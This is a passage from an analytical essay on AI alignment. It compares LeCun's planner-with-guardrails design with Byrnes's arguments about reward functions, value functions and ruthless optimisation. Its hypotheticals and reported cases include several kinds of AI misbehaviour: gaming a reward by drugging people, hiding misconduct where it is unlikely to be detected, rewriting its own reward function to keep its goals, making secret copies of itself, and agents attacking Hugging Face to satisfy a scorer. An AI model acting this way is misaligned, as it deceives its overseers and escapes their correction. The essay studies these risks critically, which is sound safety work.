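where $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state at step $t$, $g_k$ is the cost from guardrail $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\hat{C}$ is the critic's estimate of later costs. This is direct optimisation in Millidge's sense, though LeCun also expects the agent to turn frequent plans into habits that need no search.

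V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, has the perception module, the world model and the search, but the search minimized only the distance from a goal image. The experiments therefore did not test whether guardrails work.

### Control at decision time

Developers make a language model safer mainly by training it on examples of good and bad answers. A user can sometimes bypass this training with a prompt unlike any of the examples. In LeCun's design, the user could change the task objective but not the guardrails, and the planner would apply the guardrails to every plan it considered.

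In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal, which was to build AI systems that could act only towards the objectives people gave them, subject to guardrails. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, and there would be many simple ones, such as not running people over.

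LeCun's slides also contain a mathematical argument against language models. If each word has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of $n$ words is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of $e = 0.001$ per word, the chance of text with no errors is about 37% for 1,000 words and 0.005% for 10,000. The formula, $(1-e)^n$, assumes errors are independent and the model never corrects one. Language-model agents run tests and fix their mistakes, which is partly how they can work for hours. A planner's prediction errors also accumulate over a long plan. The argument therefore gives little reason to think planners are easier to control.

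The guardrails are a better reason, but they depend on the world model's predictions. Suppose the delivery robot works in a hospital, where pushing past a patient lowers a plan's total penalty by 4 points and a guardrail adds 50 points multiplied by the predicted chance of a collision. The robot will push past whenever its world model predicts a chance below 8%. If the real chance in one corridor is 20% but the model predicts 1%, the robot will still push past. Forbidding every plan with a predicted collision would stop the planner from trading predicted collisions for speed, but it would still favor fast routes where the model fails to predict a collision.

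LeCun's guardrails could resist a user's tricks and still fail under the planner's own search. They are most promising for quantities that sensors measure well, such as force or speed. Submission and empathy are much harder to write as cost functions.

### Byrnes's criticism of the cost terms

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that LeCun's design might lead to kind and controllable AI. But he argues that nobody knows what intrinsic-cost code would achieve this, and that LeCun's suggestions would probably make things worse.

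Hunger, pain and curiosity each give an agent a reason to escape human control. If a robot is designed to avoid low battery charge and people might refuse to recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. An agent that dislikes pain or boredom has a similar reason to make sure people can't impose them. Removing these drives would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Alignment researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

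LeCun also proposed social drives, such as finding human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He gave few details, so Byrnes guessed at an implementation. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate it from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether one is praising the robot and whether one is in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers would then freeze the network inside the cost module.

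An AI could do extremely well by this measure if it strapped people to beds and gave them heroin until they thanked it deliriously. They would be joyful, close by, full of praise and free of pain. Byrnes says only that the design gives no strong reason to think the AI wouldn't do this.

He identifies two places where the agent must generalise beyond its experience. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent's search can exploit errors in both. For example, an AI that enjoys films of happy people might edit them and discover that certain strange textures, the equivalent of evaluation-child's blackboard symbols, make the frozen network give enormous scores.

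One reader objected that LeCun's cost module receives abstract states from the world model, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the frozen cost module generalise, but people would then have to label states that they could not easily interpret. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its states may change while the cost module stays fixed. Another reader proposed slowing the world model's learning, perhaps so much that it changed little over any five-year period, so that people and interpretation tools could keep up. That would address the mismatch, but slow learning is a serious drawback in an agent meant to learn about the world.

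Most of this criticism is about what the cost function rewards. A policy trained without a planner on the same cost function could also learn to drug people. The film example depends more on search, because an agent that can test many edits before showing anyone the result is more likely to find the faulty textures.

### A value function that judges thoughts

Byrnes studies what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would use the same kinds of learning and planning as the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he classes it as a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning and considers it more like MuZero than like language models for the purposes of safety.

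Programmers would write its reward function, which plays the part of innate drives. The agent would learn a value function from the rewards it receives. When it imagines a plan, the value function judges the plan, and the agent pursues it if the judgement is favourable. The reward function responds only after something has happened. A standard rule for training the value function is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

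Here $r$ is the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose the agent moves from a state it values at 6 to one it values at 10, and receives a reward of 4. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the surprise $\delta$ is 8, and the value of the first state rises to 6.8.

Training makes the value function approximate future reward in familiar situations, but its estimate for a plan the agent has never tried can differ from the reward the plan would produce. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of someone who avoids an addictive drug because their value function assigns a low value to taking it, even though taking it would produce a large reward. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which reduces the reward they would get from opioids.

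An AI agent could dislike the prospect of its reward function changing its goals, and rewrite the function first. The reward function could not correct that plan in time, because it would respond only after the agent had carried out the plan.

This agent need not want reward or high ratings. Like value-child, it judges its plans by learned values. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes says an agent might sincerely want to write a good scientific paper, though he thinks it is more likely to want to impress the graders. He expects trouble in either case, because a secret copy of itself with money and computers would help the agent achieve either goal.

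### Ruthlessness and imitation

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, February 2026) argues that superintelligent AI will be ruthless by default, meaning that it would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its goals, and would not care whether people lived or died. An AI that runs a company for years can't be choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds successful ones. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice.

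The first is consequentialism, in which the AI has target outcomes and searches for actions that achieve them. Byrnes includes reinforcement learning and model-based planning here, since both favour whatever actions achieve the objective. An AI of this kind with the objective of making a person happy would favour drugging them if that worked best. He thinks a solution probably exists, but by July 2026 he was urging researchers not to build general AI from reinforcement learning and search until they had a much better plan for making it friendly.

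The second explanation is imitation. When a language model learns from text that the next letter is "a", it also learns to write "a" in that context. According to Byrnes, people don't work this way. Someone who sees an admired friend skateboarding may want to try it, but seeing a despised acquaintance do it can put them off. A language model imitates without such a motive, and most of the people it imitates are not ruthless.

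To show how much imitation contributes, Byrnes imagines a model solving a difficult mathematical problem. Before training, it has a probability of $10^{-50}$ of writing a correct answer. After it has learned to predict human text, the probability is 0.1%, and further training, mostly by reinforcement, raises it to 30%. One can measure each improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling:

$$\log_2 \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156, \qquad \log_2 \frac{0.3}{10^{-3}} \approx 8$$

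By this measure, imitation accounts for about 95% of the improvement. The figures are invented, but *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) also presents some evidence. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models without the final reinforcement training could generally solve the same problems as models with it, if allowed up to about 1,000 attempts. The written reasoning of current models is also still fairly readable, although reinforcement learning often does nothing to keep it so. Byrnes warns that the experiments used outdated open models, and that another 2025 study reported reinforcement learning solving problems the original model never solved.

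*RL in Name Only* (2025) questions whether this training needs the methods of reinforcement learning. In the usual formulation, a state is just the text the model has written so far, and the paper considers this a degenerate decision problem. That supports Byrnes's view that language models differ from the agents he describes. But describing the training more simply would not make it safer, because the training would still favour whatever answers pass the test.

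Byrnes expects more reinforcement learning to make language models more ruthless. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he divides a model's behaviour into sincere niceness, insincere niceness that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and openly bad behaviour. Training on human ratings reduces the openly bad behaviour, but raters can't tell sincere niceness from insincere niceness. Training on checkable tasks then selects for success by any means, which he expects to increase insincere niceness and reduce sincere niceness.

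### Readers' objections

Levoso, a reader of the 2026 argument about superintelligence, pointed out that reinforcement learning was taking up a growing share of language-model training. Levoso also doubted that an AI must either imitate people or be ruthless. People pursue results and invent new things while caring about one another, so an AI that imitated them well enough might do the same.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He doubts that they would develop new sciences as humanity has. He thinks they can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to invent an unknown field. If they could keep learning, they would need some test of which ideas to keep. Over time, training on that test would outweigh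 what they had learned from people, and he expects the test to reward results.

Another reader thought the AI could keep receiving character training while it learned, and could check new habits against its existing values. People seem to do something like this when they notice that a successful project has harmed someone they care about. The reader thought this had a more than 50% chance of producing a nice AI, but was less confident about superintelligence. The proposal resembles Turner's hope that an agent's values will guide its own development, and it adds a third possible source of new abilities. Neither side cites an experiment showing that the effects of character training survive prolonged learning.

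Another weakness of measuring training in bits is that some bits matter more than others for alignment. A reader of the argument about imitation noted that most of the information in a language model is facts, such as what a particular bakery sells, while its goals may take up very little. A small amount of reinforcement learning could therefore change what matters most for alignment. Byrnes largely agreed with this objection, although it makes his account less reassuring about language models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a reason to take the objection seriously, because they went to great lengths to satisfy a scorer even though they had no separate planner.

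He also believes that the human brain chooses actions by reinforcement learning and search, yet most people are not ruthless. He attributes this to an unusual reward function that no one yet knows how to reproduce. If he is right, the danger comes from combining effective optimisation with the rewards that programmers currently know how to write, rather than from planning itself.

### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

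Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour or the state of the world. Examples include points in a video game and ratings of a language model's answers. He argues that such rewards teach an agent to avoid getting caught, because undetected misbehaviour is not penalised.

Suppose the delivery robot gains 6 points by hiding a parcel in a cupboard and reporting it delivered, and loses 20 points if the manager finds out. If she finds out with probability $c$, the expected gain is

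$$6 - 20c$$

Hiding a parcel loses 12 points on average near her office, where $c = 0.9$, but gains 4 in the basement, where $c = 0.1$. A capable robot will learn to behave honestly near the office and hide parcels in the basement. A larger penalty reduces the number of places where hiding a parcel gains points on average, but the robot still learns to hide parcels in any places that remain.

The manager could set traps by secretly watching cupboards that appear unwatched. Byrnes recommends such tests as a check but doubts that they would change what the agent wants. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes does not usually lose the wish to escape, and would leave if a riot opened the gates. Similarly, a robot caught in a trap may learn only to recognise traps.

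Other remedies also seem insufficient to Byrnes. A network trained to detect misbehaviour has its own blind spots. Christiano suggested making the reward function more capable as the agent improves, and Byrnes accepts that AI assistants might catch more misconduct this way. But they would still miss some, so the agent would learn that undetected misconduct is rewarded. He rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make agents less capable.

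This argument's step from some undetected cheating to a general desire to cheat seems too quick. Byrnes himself says that training need not find the strategy with the highest reward. As in the AlphaStar example, training cannot reward a robot for using a basement cupboard if the robot never tries using it. This defence is weaker for an agent that can imagine new plans.

The alternative is a reward function that also depends on the agent's thoughts. Byrnes thinks that human social drives work this way. A person can feel bad on realising that a friend they can't see or hear is suffering. Similarly, someone who has seen a large spider doesn't feel safe after closing their eyes, because the brain seems to produce the unpleasant reward from the belief that the spider is near.

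Another example in *Reward Function Design* is pride. People often imagine how they would look to someone they admire, and Byrnes thinks this thought is itself rewarding. An agent with a drive like that might behave well in the basement even if the manager could not see the cupboard, because it would dislike picturing itself as a cheat.

A reward function can depend on the agent's thoughts and still be unsafe. A curiosity reward, for example, depends on the agent's surprise or learning, and Byrnes thinks it makes alignment harder. He has no complete account of how human social drives work or how to write them as code. A reward function that depends on thoughts could also misjudge them, and the agent might learn to think in ways that earn undeserved rewards, much as it might exploit errors in a grader of its plans.

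In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes called for a research field devoted to these questions. One reader doubted that even a well-designed reward would be enough on its own, since optimising hard for a single number tends to produce extreme results. The reader wanted to combine rewards with interpretability, limits on the agent's environment and several objectives. The experiments on reward models seem to support this approach, though several objectives help little if their errors have a common source.

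### Solutions no human has shown

Planners can find solutions that people have never demonstrated, but so can agents trained without a planner. PlayFun, a program that looked ahead in a game emulator, paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues described an evolved program that won at a form of tic-tac-toe by requesting moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. The evolutionary algorithm had just kept the players that won. DreamerV3's policy also found diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

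This ability therefore separates strongly optimised agents from close imitators. Shah made a similar argument about all strong selection. Even imitation is a matter of degree, since language models have recently produced new results in mathematics. Byrnes thinks mathematicians could quickly understand one of these results, on the unit distance conjecture, because it relied on existing ideas.

Designers can test most of a trained policy's strategies before release. This is harder with a planner, because it can find new strategies while in use, for example in a hospital corridor.

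### Errors amplified at decision time

Training can exploit an imperfect score as thoroughly as a planner can. The language model trained on legal questions got worse even though it did not compare plans before each answer. Error amplification in general is therefore not specific to planners.

Training a policy and planning explicitly favour somewhat different errors. Training improves a policy's average score over many situations, so the policy mainly learns to exploit mistakes that recur. Suppose a rating network overrates routes past the manager's office in every building, and also overrates one arbitrary route that differs in each building. A policy will probably learn to pass the office, but the arbitrary mistakes follow no simple pattern it could learn. A planner that compares every route can exploit both kinds of mistake in each new building.

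Giving a planner more computing power after release can also make the problem worse, as Tian and colleagues found on the Wall task. This risk distinguishes search at decision time from a fixed policy, but it also applies to a language model that writes 100 answers and submits the highest-rated one. Designers therefore can't assume that an agent without a planning module avoids it.

### An objective that people can inspect and change

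Planners have an advantage here because their parts are separate. The designers of LeCun's agent could add a guardrail without changing the rest. Byrnes also thinks it helps to know which part of an agent is the world model and which is the value function, even if each contains a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret.

How quickly an explicit planner's preferences can be changed depends on what judges its plans. If the planner judges its predictions with a written cost function, a change to that function takes effect at once. In Byrnes's agent, a learned value function, or critic, judges plans, so rewriting the reward function changes the agent's preferences only as new rewards arrive. One of his readers added that a critic might itself learn to plan, as the Sokoban agents did, in which case it would do more than evaluate plans.

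A separate objective could also express more than a preferred final state. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that judges each plan both by how many paperclips would result and by whether people would remain in control throughout. If $P(p)$ and $H(p)$ are those judgements of plan $p$, it could choose by

$$\underset{p}{\arg\max}\; \left[\, w_P P(p) + w_H H(p) \right]$$

with weights $w_P$ and $w_H$. An agent that cared only about the final state might take control from people and return it later. This one would count that against the plan. Designers could inspect and adjust the weights, but $H$ would depend on a learned concept of human control, and the search would favour plans that exploited its errors.

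A user can also redirect a language model easily, by giving it a new instruction in words. But the instruction doesn't replace the motives the model acquired in training, and the user can't look up how much weight the model will give the instruction. Explicit planners are easier to control in this respect, as long as their objectives are readable and they have neither the wish nor the ability to prevent changes.

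### Behaviour less tied to training data

Agents trained by imitation stay closest to their training data. Reinforcement learning weakens this connection by rewarding successful behaviour whether or not people behave that way. A planner such as V-JEPA 2 is connected to its data mainly through its world model.

This too is mostly a difference between imitators and strongly optimised agents, and designers can adjust how closely a system follows human behaviour. A planner stays close to human behaviour if it chooses only among routes a human porter might take, while a language model can move away from human behaviour as developers add reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects developers to weaken any penalty for unfamiliar plans because they want AI that produces new ideas.

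The change can happen gradually in a language model, without anyone adding a planner. A safety rule that covered only systems with a separate world model and search algorithm would miss it.
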